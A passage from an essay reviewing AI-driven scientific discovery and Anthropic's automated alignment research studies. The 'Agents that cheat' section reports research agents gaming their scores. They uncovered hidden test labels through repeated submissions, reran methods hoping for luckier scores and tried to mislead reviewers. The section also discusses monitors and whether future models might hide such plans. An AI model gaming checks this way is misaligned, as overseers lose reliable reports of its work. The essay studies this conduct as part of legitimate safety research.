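Bao and colleagues think the cause lies in the training corpus. Scientists often leave failed experiments unpublished, so knowledge of what doesn't work stays in notebooks, rejected grant applications and laboratory conversations. They argue that no amount of reasoning over published papers can recover a result that nobody recorded. The data processing inequality supports this when the published papers contain no information about the result. But they often do contain some. For example, if reported effects shrink each time a larger study appears, a model could infer that the true effect may be zero.

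Another, simpler explanation is that the team asked for hypotheses without asking for null ones, so the experiment measured what models propose by default. A researcher can request null hypotheses, but it is unknown how good they would be.

The team then looked for the same pattern in 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with no null claim had been falling for years, probably because of reforms such as registering a study's plan in advance. It rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Bao and colleagues attribute the rise to language models, and the timing fits. But a model asked to polish an abstract might drop a null claim even though the research is unchanged, and counting abstracts can't distinguish this from a change in what scientists study.

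### Can a program recognise a novel idea?

FunSearch needed a program that could score each candidate. A similar search for scientific hypotheses would need an automatic judge of ideas, and many researchers already use language models for this. Bao and colleagues compared such models' ratings with those of the scientists in their study. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' by more than 0.35 on any quality, so they accounted for at most 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings.

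The team also took 5,000 pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated differently, and counted how often each method preferred the idea that the scientist had rated higher. The results for novelty include the following.

| Method | Agreement with the scientist |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring each idea separately | 30% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea separately | 43% |
| Best general-purpose reward model | 51% |
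| Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing the two ideas | 53% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two ideas | 61% |
| Reward model trained on scientists' ratings (biology only) | 69% |

Random guessing would agree half the time. Models that scored ideas separately did worse because they gave nearly every idea a similar, fairly good score, so they often preferred neither. Models did better when they compared two ideas directly, but their choice could change when the team rephrased the question. Measures based on unusual phrases or distance from existing text were also close to chance.

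Scientists' judgments are an uncertain standard too. In 26,731 conference submissions, Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. If there is a correct order and each reviewer independently gets it right with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.61 when q is about 0.73. On that assumption, a perfect judge would agree with any one reviewer only 73% of the time. This figure is only a guide, because conference papers are not hypotheses, but it suggests that part of the disagreement comes from the experts. Compared with 73%, the trained reward model's 69% looks respectable. However, that model learned biologists' current taste, which may undervalue a new concept.

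### Looking for ideas that people would miss

If models converge on familiar ideas, developers can try to steer them toward less familiar ones. In *Alien Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) looked for research directions that make sense but that few researchers would think of. They had a model break each of 7,339 conference papers about language models into short statements of a technique or insight. They then grouped similar statements into 2,457 "idea atoms", which can form about 2.5 billion sets of three.

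They then trained two small networks. One learned which atoms occur together in the same paper, as a measure of coherence. The other learned which atoms occur together in the work of the same researcher, as a measure of how readily a typical researcher would think of the combination. The coherence network proposed 10,000 sets. The team ranked them from most to least coherent and, separately, from least to most likely to occur to a researcher. With r_C and r_A as a set's places in the two rankings, its score was

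1/(60 + r_C) + 1/(60 + r_A).

The 300 highest-scoring sets were the "alien" ideas. They covered more of the atoms than ideas from Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, which kept reusing the same few atoms even when asked for novel combinations. The alien ideas also shared more atoms with the closest real paper than random sets did, an average of 1.66 out of three compared with 1.01. When a model wrote up each set as a short article, the alien ideas were further from existing papers than the two models' ideas.

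The method's scoring formula doesn't require a set to rank high for both coherence and strangeness. A set ranked first for coherence and last for strangeness scores 0.0165, while one ranked 100th for both scores only 0.0125. Some of the "alien" ideas may therefore be quite ordinary.

The evaluation is also weak, because no expert rated the ideas and nobody carried them out. In the study by Bao and colleagues, distance from existing text was one of the measures that barely agreed with scientists' judgments. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list of atoms allows only new combinations of concepts already in the literature. The approach still has some support from the history of science, since the most cited papers in Uzzi's study also combined a few unusual pairs with mostly conventional material.

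### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Part of it resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that they tried agents because ordinary programs search DNA databases for features someone has specified in advance, and so miss other anomalies. A human expert can notice those but can't read billions of sequences.

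*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how scientists gave AI agents one brief, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent carried out each task and another reviewed it. They collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

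An agent made the discovery on a detour, when it was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and remarked that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them. The system, which Anthropic calls ART, consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), and Anthropic claims only the array and the partner gene as new.

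In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces separate short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the array probably has a function, though nobody knows what it is. The team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and there is no evidence that ART can edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who took his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding", as Recul recounts. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that the researchers say they have studied these structures since 2022. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had also been sharing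 the research with Claude, and that Mestre kept dissertation drafts in a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and says he could not prove it. He thinks it more likely that existing knowledge and human guidance played a larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

In September, The New York Times reported Anthropic's reply that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that the company's biology team had no access to them. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that the scientists had given "only high-level direction".

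A rough calculation suggests how much that direction contributed. By naming reverse transcriptases, the scientists reduced 1.9 billion clusters to about 200,000, a selection of 13 bits. The agents reduced those to 19 reports, another 13 bits, and choosing one report for the laboratory took about 4 more. These figures measure only how far each step narrowed the search. Naming the enzymes took a biologist a moment, but it was a good choice because of what biologists already knew about them. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas made a similar point to CNN, noting that four of the six people behind the preprint are senior molecular biologists.

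If Mestre and Anthropic are both right, the agents independently found a pattern that a specialist had already found but not yet published. The pattern would be new to the model but not to the world. Finding it would still be good evidence of ability, because a specialist considered it worth years of work. If the drafts somehow reached the model, the discovery would be evidence of very little. As in the dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, outsiders would need dated records from both sides to decide which happened. They can't yet compare the two findings, because Mestre's work is unpublished.

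### Have discoveries become more frequent?

Single cases like ART are hard to judge, so another approach is to count discoveries and see whether the rate has changed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this using public records in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). It found the clearest rise in discoveries of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use.

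| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | In 2026, up to the date shown |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

AI is credited in the records with 15 of the 36 flaws in cURL and at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL, but with only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927. Many of the new discoveries are also minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. According to the security firm VulnCheck, the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers had used grew by 10%. That gap may narrow, because attacks can come months after a disclosure.

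METR found some acceleration in mathematics, and the autumn's proofs have since made it much clearer. It found none in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency. One was the exponent for matrix multiplication, where six improvements since 2010 had lowered the record by a total of 0.0024. The October AI result lowered it by about 0.12, fifty times as much. Other measures, such as the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model, showed no clear change up to August.

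The algorithm results are some evidence against the view that models make discoveries wherever results are easy to check. Anyone can test a new version of Stockfish by having it play thousands of games, yet METR could find only one change for which a language model was credited, and it made the program 0.6% faster. METR found the absence of a rise somewhat puzzling. It suggested that people may have spent much more on searching for vulnerabilities, that some problems may suit models better than others, and that AI companies may keep improvements to their own algorithms secret.

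None of METR's series comes from biology, chemistry or medicine. Scientists in those fields mostly judge each other's work qualitatively, and when they do use a single number, it is usually for a problem whose answers are easy to check. Nobody has a count for these fields like the one for OpenSSL. A count of published hypotheses would not work, because models can very easily add to it, and a count of confirmed results would grow only as fast as laboratories could run the tests.

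## What have automated alignment researchers found?

Many alignment experiments consist of training a small model and measuring how it behaves. An agent can do this by itself in an hour or two, whereas biologists have to wait for a laboratory to test a model's hypothesis. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which agents repeated this process many times and a program scored each attempt.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

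The study from April concerns weak-to-strong supervision: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems that know more than they do. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The models saw two replies to the same message and had to predict which one people preferred. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

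PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "student" and "teacher" are the two models' accuracies, and "ceiling" is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is also right 60% of the time scores 0, and one that is right 75% of the time scores 0.75.

A student model can beat its teacher because it has both the teacher's labels and the knowledge in its own weights. It learned that knowledge from its training corpus, which probably includes a good deal about what makes a reply helpful. The limit set by the data processing inequality therefore depends on both the labels and the weights. A good method lets the student use more of the information in its weights.

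Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours. Each agent had its own workspace for training models and could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code with the others, and send predictions to a server for scoring. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Their run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

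The difference is large, but the comparison favours the agents in several ways. The two people were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent their own. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so they chose between methods partly by how well each did on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which is used to choose a method rather than judge it.

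### Mathematics, code and a production model

A better test is whether a method works on data that played no part in its discovery. Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on chat data and applied them to judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code.

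The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify the method as "EM Posterior", which had scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the test doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have done. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's summary both describe the tested method as the agents' best.

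The way EM Posterior works suggests why it failed. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the student's own opinion. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time and prefers reply B, while the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better. The combined probability for A is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%,

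so the method overrules the teacher. If the student gives A only a 52% chance, the result is 32% and the teacher's label stands. Wen and colleagues found that the production model's preferences were too faint to correct many labels. They had asked it only for a one-token choice between A and B, and they suspect that a better way of asking would have brought out stronger opinions.

The null result is evidence about only one method, applied in one way, but it fits a broader pattern that Wen and colleagues describe, in which agents exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

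### Ten alignment failures

The August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is broader. It gave each of ten failures to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Four other agents first surveyed the literature. The research agents then proposed training methods, wrote each one up as a short paper before seeing any result, and trained a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes. Each team had up to 48 hours and could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any data from the tests.

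Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The researchers scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average is 60%.

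| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes about them | 60% |
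| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents did produce new results. The top method for every failure beat the untrained model even on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost every comparison under Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model grades the response.

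Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The abstract of this version describes the methods as "preserving general capability". Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, has a narrower title and adds "largely" to this description.

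The results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When a team optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 71% of the gap there and 69% on one unseen benchmark, but only 2% on another, and it made the model worse on a fourth. In a longer run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission looked more than twice as safe as the eventual winner because it refused more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers had anticipated this and set up a check that rejected it. Although the agents found the methods, people had already worked out much of what to rule out.

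Chen and colleagues also tried a case closer to real use, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best set of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is stronger than that of April's attempt on a production model. However, the agent was optimising for its score on the same audit that measured its success, and the audit covered only ten kinds of failure. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

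### Thirty human ideas

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with people by collecting 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the human ideas on all seven. On jailbreaks, for example, the best of seven human ideas closed 10% of the gap, while the agents' best method closed 67%.

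The size of the agents' lead depends on whether one compares their best methods with the average human proposal or the best one. In its summary of the August study, Anthropic reports that human proposals for addressing deception closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods across several runs closed 85%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

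The people also had to submit their ideas without testing them, while an agent could see its score, change its method and try again. The reported method was the best of roughly 150, and picking the best of many noisy scores overstates how good it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score were off by about 3 points at random, the top score would be about 8 points too high. That would matter for sycophancy, where the best human idea closed 12% of the gap and the agents' best closed 26%, but it could not explain the result for jailbreaks.

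The agents won by testing and revising their ideas. On the four failures for which a valid human idea scored above zero, a team of agents needed between 2.8 and 14.5 hours to pass the best one, so the agents' first ideas were no better than the best human ideas. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the contest as a direct comparison and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine. Cost favours that arrangement. Five agents at $4 an hour each cost $128 plus computing for 6.4 hours of work, the average across all seven failures, while a researcher who spent the full eight hours on one idea cost $1,200.

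Winning on the benchmarks may also change behaviour less than it seems to. For deception, the researchers audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, too, most of the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard. The researchers audited only four methods for each of the two failures, but the results suggest that the last part of the search mostly improved the benchmark score.

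### What a starting idea is worth

Chen and colleagues then ran 30 new searches that each began with one of the human ideas, and 30 that let the agents choose where to begin. The two groups did about equally well. This doesn't show that human ideas are useless to the agents, because every team had read a survey of human research before it began. It shows that adding one more human idea to the survey helped little.

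In April, by contrast, starting points made a large difference. Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or reweighting the data. A team without these directions soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. That team still reached almost three times the human baseline, but it progressed more slowly and finished well below the team with directions. A direction chosen from a dozen possibilities carries less than 4 bits of information, but it helped the agents much as a hint helped AlphaEvolve with Nikodym sets.

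Directions helped in one study and not in the other, but the tasks, models and instructions all differed, so the two results don't show why. An experiment on jailbreaks suggests a possible reason. Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas, sorted the agents' methods into eight families, and measured variety as the entropy across those families. The team began with 1.9 bits of variety, compared with 1.5 for a team that shared one idea. The difference vanished within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the run all teams were near 0.4 bits, which is the entropy of a team that uses one family for 92% of its methods and another for 8%. The human ideas made the agents' methods more varied at first, but the shared scores then led the agents back to similar methods.

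The agents usually settled on the families of methods that dominated the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of proposals had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on 2023 work by Wei and colleagues. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers over the other. On jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, however, the agents at first trained the model to imitate good answers, then switched to preference optimisation once it scored better.

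Wen and colleagues found that having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before the search did not help. The pool leaned heavily toward self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When left to choose their own, they would run a small test of an idea's main assumption before running a full experiment.

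Agents could also learn more from a failure than its score. If a training run collapses because the updates to the weights are too large, an evolutionary search like FunSearch records a bad result and may drop the idea. An agent can read the log, correct the setting and run it again. This is a modest form of the judgement that Gowers called "nose", although Wen and colleagues suspect that a large variety of inexpensive attempts may substitute for good taste. The agents' logs also record failures, so as training data they could supply some of the knowledge about what doesn't work that scientists seldom publish.

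### Inside four of the methods

High scores don't show how original the methods were. For that we have to look at how they work.

One of April's best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, begins with contrast-consistent search, a published technique for finding a direction in a model's internal activity that behaves like truth, without using labels. Where that direction and the teacher agree, the method gives the example more weight in training. It then makes small random changes to the student and moves toward those that raise a score for being confident and consistent:

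score = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|.

Here p is the probability the student gives to the reply shown first being better, and q is the same probability after the two replies swap places. A student with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 prefers the same reply both times and scores 0.8. One with p = 0.9 and q = 0.9 prefers whichever reply comes first and scores 0.16. A student that always preferred the longer reply would also score well, so the teacher's labels and the truth-like direction have to steer the student away from rules like that.

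Wen and colleagues single out Overlap Density, with a PGR of 0.75, as "alien". It keeps only half of the teacher's labels, chosen by a weighted sum of four measures:

- how well a simple classifier can predict the label from the student's internal representation of the example;
- how many similar examples have the same label;
- how many similar examples there are;
- how close the teacher's confidence is to 89%.

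The last measure marks down a label the teacher gave with 99% confidence, even though most people would keep the labels the teacher was surest of, on the theory that the teacher may have used a shortcut. Another of the agents' methods made the opposite assumption, trained first on the most confident labels, and scored 0.68. Both methods did far better than the human baseline, so neither score is good evidence for the theory behind its method.

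Overlap Density also resembles earlier human work. In December 2024, Shin, Cooper and Sala used the same name in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* for a measure of how many examples contain both an easy pattern that the weak model can learn and a harder one that only the strong model can. The agents' formula is different, but it is also meant to find examples from which a student can learn more than its teacher has learned. Checking labels against similar examples is an old way to find mistakes in data.

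A third method, which reached 0.62, uses epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure that Finzi and colleagues had proposed in January. It calculates how much the student's loss on each example drops between the first and last encounters. This drop is close to a single term in the loss-curve estimate of epiplexity. The method then smooths the labels of the 40% of examples with the smallest drops toward "undecided", most strongly where the drop is smallest. With smoothing of one half, for example, a label of 0.9 becomes 0.7.

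| Example | First loss | Last loss | Drop | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard but learnable | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | Label kept |
| Mislabelled at random | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Label softened |
| Easy and correct | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Label softened |

These invented figures show a weakness, since a small drop can mean either a bad label or an easy one. For years, researchers had also been using changes in loss during training to find doubtful labels. The new part was using a measure published only about three months earlier. Applying a new concept that quickly is useful, but people supplied both the concept and the directions from which the agents started.

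In the August study, Chen and colleagues print the best human idea for deception beside the agents' best method, which allows a closer comparison. A small model may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but still agree with a passage that says it is Sydney. Both proposals train the model to give the same answer under such pressure as it gives to a plain question. Both also cite the same earlier paper on this kind of consistency training, though the agent gives the wrong title and year.

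The human proposal concentrates on prompts where the model gave in. The agent's method, "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", adds pairs of passages that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model must correct the false statement and continue from the true one, which should keep it from learning to contradict everything. The human proposal also included true statements as a safeguard, so the agent's refinement was to make the passages in each pair match exactly. The agent drew the statements from a list of only 50 facts, few enough for a model to memorise. But the method also reduced deception in Petri's newly invented situations, so the model probably learned something more general.

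| Method | Known before | Possible new combination | New concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | Truth-like directions; random search over weights | Joining them, with swapped replies as the test | No sign of one |
| Overlap Density | The name and purpose; checks against similar examples | The four-part score | Weak case, for distrusting very confident labels |
| Epiplexity | The measure; finding bad labels from changes in loss | Using the measure to soften labels | No |
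| Truth-conditional routing | Consistency training; matched examples | Pairs that differ only in truth | No |

The middle column is tentative, because someone may have published one of these combinations under another name. On this evidence, the agents were original in how they combined and adjusted known parts, as in most of the mathematics up to August. Some of their most informative findings were about which parts matter. On sycophancy, agents restricted to imitating good answers closed at most 6% of the gap, whatever data they used. Letting them also train a model to stay close to a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%, and lifting all the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. This was one run of each kind on one model, but it gives other researchers an idea of where to look.

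### Asking for novelty

Chen and colleagues also had three Claude models rate the novelty of the ideas from 1 to 100. The models gave one rating for distance from earlier work and another for surprise, meaning how unlikely a researcher who knew the literature would be to come up with the idea.

| Group | Distance from earlier work | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 45 | 42 |
| Typical agent ideas | 37 | 33 |
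| Agents' winning methods | 42 | 36 |

On the surprise scale, a score of 33 is in the range for obvious combinations of standard techniques, and 42 is just inside the range for sensible adaptations that are not immediately obvious. So the human ideas were somewhat more original, even though the agents' methods scored higher on the benchmarks.

The researchers then ran two new searches in which an agent could train a model only if a Claude judge scored its idea above 60 for surprise. The winning method's surprise score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The best human idea scored 36 on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking. Part of this rise was automatic because the filter rejected ideas scoring 60 or below. Models are also unreliable judges of novelty, as Bao and colleagues found with scientific hypotheses. But the distance scores, which the filter did not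 use, also rose, from 47 to 57 on sycophancy and from 47 to 69 on power seeking.

The agents could therefore produce less conventional ideas when the rules required it, so their usual conformity is partly a habit that developers can change with a simple rule. It is less clear whether those ideas were better. On sycophancy, the novel method closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% without the filter, but it did worse in the Petri audit, where it was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the two methods tied on the benchmarks, and the novel one was far safer in the audit. There was only one search for each failure, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

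People may still have an advantage in deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) studied agents and people building benchmarks together and found that people still played a pivotal part, particularly in coming up with ideas. This doesn't contradict the August result, because Chen and colleagues gave their agents finished benchmarks rather than having them build new ones.

### Agents that cheat

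Agents in both studies tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In April, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On programming tasks, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also identified which language model had written each solution and which models tended to be right.

The most inventive trick used the scoring server to uncover test labels that the researchers had tried to hide. An agent changed its prediction for only one test example and submitted again. If the score rose, the new label was correct, and if it fell, the old one was. To save effort, the agents did this only for the five examples they were least sure of. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks that used the server only when the limit was very strict, at about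 ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries.

The August study had stronger defences against cheating. The agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, and never saw the test examples. A monitor read the code for each method before it ran. Afterwards, other models searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 (2.4%), none of which became a reported result. In 26 of these, an agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery". In ten, an agent imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer, with some attempts falling into more than one group.

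That figure includes only what the monitors caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. It warns that future models may not. The monitors were Claude models too, so they may share some of the agents' blind spots. *Aligning Autoresearch* also introduced a test called HackBench and found that current research agents could not locate cheating in research well enough.

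Cheating rates also vary widely with the task. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured reward hacking by agents that write fast low-level code for processors. The initial agent cheated in 55% of 38 test cases. After the system repeatedly rewrote its own program to get better research scores, the rate fell to 32%, compared with 39% for a version designed by people. The decline is encouraging because nobody had selected for honesty, but 32% is still far higher than the August agents' 2.4%. Those agents worked under rules meant to make cheating difficult, and their low rate may owe as much to the rules as to the agents.

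Both of Anthropic's studies depend on a score that can reveal a bad method. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to produce research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors, even when the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. They also expect these errors to be harder for people to spot than errors in human work. The failed trial on Sonnet 4 was a mild case of a convincing result that did not hold up, and the researchers discovered it only because they could run the method on another model and measure its performance. Anthropic has released the code for both studies, so other groups can check the results in the same way.

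## What does alignment research need that a model cannot work out from its inputs?

The agents in Anthropic's two studies could train a model, measure it and try again. Many alignment questions cannot be studied this way. The table sorts the questions by what would answer them.

| Question | Example | What would answer it | Is computation alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What follows from a definition? | Can a powerful optimiser have effects in only one domain? | A proof | In principle, if the axioms settle it |
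| How does an AI system behave? | Does a training method make a given model less deceptive? | An experiment | Only if the experiment is self-contained |
| What do people want? | How much privacy would users give up for convenience? | People, or records of what they have said and done | No |
| Is a judgement sound? | Does a safety case justify using a new model? | Nobody agrees on a test | Only in part |

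A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Like most research projects, it involves several of these kinds of questions.

### Theorems about agents

Agent foundations is the branch of alignment research that looks for mathematical definitions of agency, optimisation and related concepts. One question in *My research agenda in agent foundations* is whether a system can be powerful at optimising (steering the world towards particular outcomes) while its effects stay within a limited domain. Once someone has defined these terms, the answer follows from the definitions and adds no information to them. A model with enough computing time could find a proof without any new observation, unless the axioms leave the question open, which Kurt Gödel showed can happen.

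The definitions are harder to obtain this way. *Agent foundations* points out that mathematical axioms don't have to match anything real. A theorem about agents with one fixed goal applies to a language model only if the model behaves like such an agent. We have to observe the model to find out whether it does, and choosing a definition worth studying takes judgement.

### Facts about AI systems

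An experiment on a small model is nearly self-contained, so an agent with enough hardware can run it without more facts about the world. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that this gives alignment researchers an advantage over biologists and physicists, because alignment researchers can inspect every part of the system they study and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

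A model in public use also responds to users, websites and attackers, so its behaviour depends on facts about them that its developers may not know. Developers can learn many of these facts by monitoring the model, but only after people have started using it.

It is harder to find out whether a highly capable system would misbehave if it had a real opportunity to cause serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely create that opportunity and watch. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. These experiments give measurable results, but someone still has to judge what the results imply about the more capable system.

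### What people want

People's preferences are contingent facts, so a model can't derive them from logic. Its training corpus already contains a lot of evidence about them, in laws, complaints, reviews and novels. It contains less about any particular user, and very little about choices that nobody has faced yet.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats feedback from people as a chain. A person wants something (U), forms a judgement about it (H), and expresses that judgement as feedback (Y), for instance by clicking on the better of two answers. Everyone can see the context S, such as the question that the model was answering. The learner sees only Y and S, so the data processing inequality gives

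I(U;Y|S) ≤ C,

where C is the capacity of the narrower of the two steps, averaged over contexts.

Cao then uses Fano's inequality to turn missing information into a minimum error rate. Suppose that what the person wants is one of M equally likely possibilities. Identifying it takes log₂ M bits, and the feedback supplies at most C of them. Now imagine that someone tells the learner whether its best guess is right, which is worth at most 1 bit. If the guess is right, nothing is missing any more. If it is wrong, at most log₂ M bits are still missing. On average, the missing bits therefore can't exceed 1 + P(error) × log₂ M, which means that

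P(error) ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

With 1,024 possibilities and one yes-or-no answer, the error rate is at least 80%. Lowering this minimum to 10% requires 8 bits of feedback, or 17 bits if there are about a million possibilities. Cao multiplies the minimum error rate by the smallest loss a wrong guess can cause to get a lower bound on the average loss.

The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that collecting more labels cannot overcome the limit. This conclusion assumes that each piece of feedback concerns a newly drawn target, and that the learner has to act on that target after one piece. Feedback about other targets can teach the learner how people express themselves, but not what this person wants now. Much real feedback does not fit these assumptions, because users keep many of the same values from one day to the next and a model can ask again.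 Ten accurate yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of 1,024 possibilities. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, it carries at most 0.53 bits, so getting 8 bits takes at least 16 answers.

Asking again helps only with errors that vary from one answer to the next. Suppose a patient is equally likely to be happier with or without an operation, the patient has a 10% chance of misjudging which, and a clerk misrecords 10% of answers. One recorded answer carries 0.32 bits of information about what would make the patient happier. A thousand would be enough to infer the patient's judgement almost perfectly, but they would still carry only 0.53 bits, because they all record the same judgement. Cao's bottleneck is real in this form, and any further information would have to come from elsewhere, such as from people who have had the operation.

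Cao's bound also assumes that every possibility is equally likely to someone who knows the context. A model trained on human writing starts with a much better idea of what people want. If that writing narrows 1,024 possibilities to 8, the minimum error rate after one yes-or-no answer falls from 80% to 33%.

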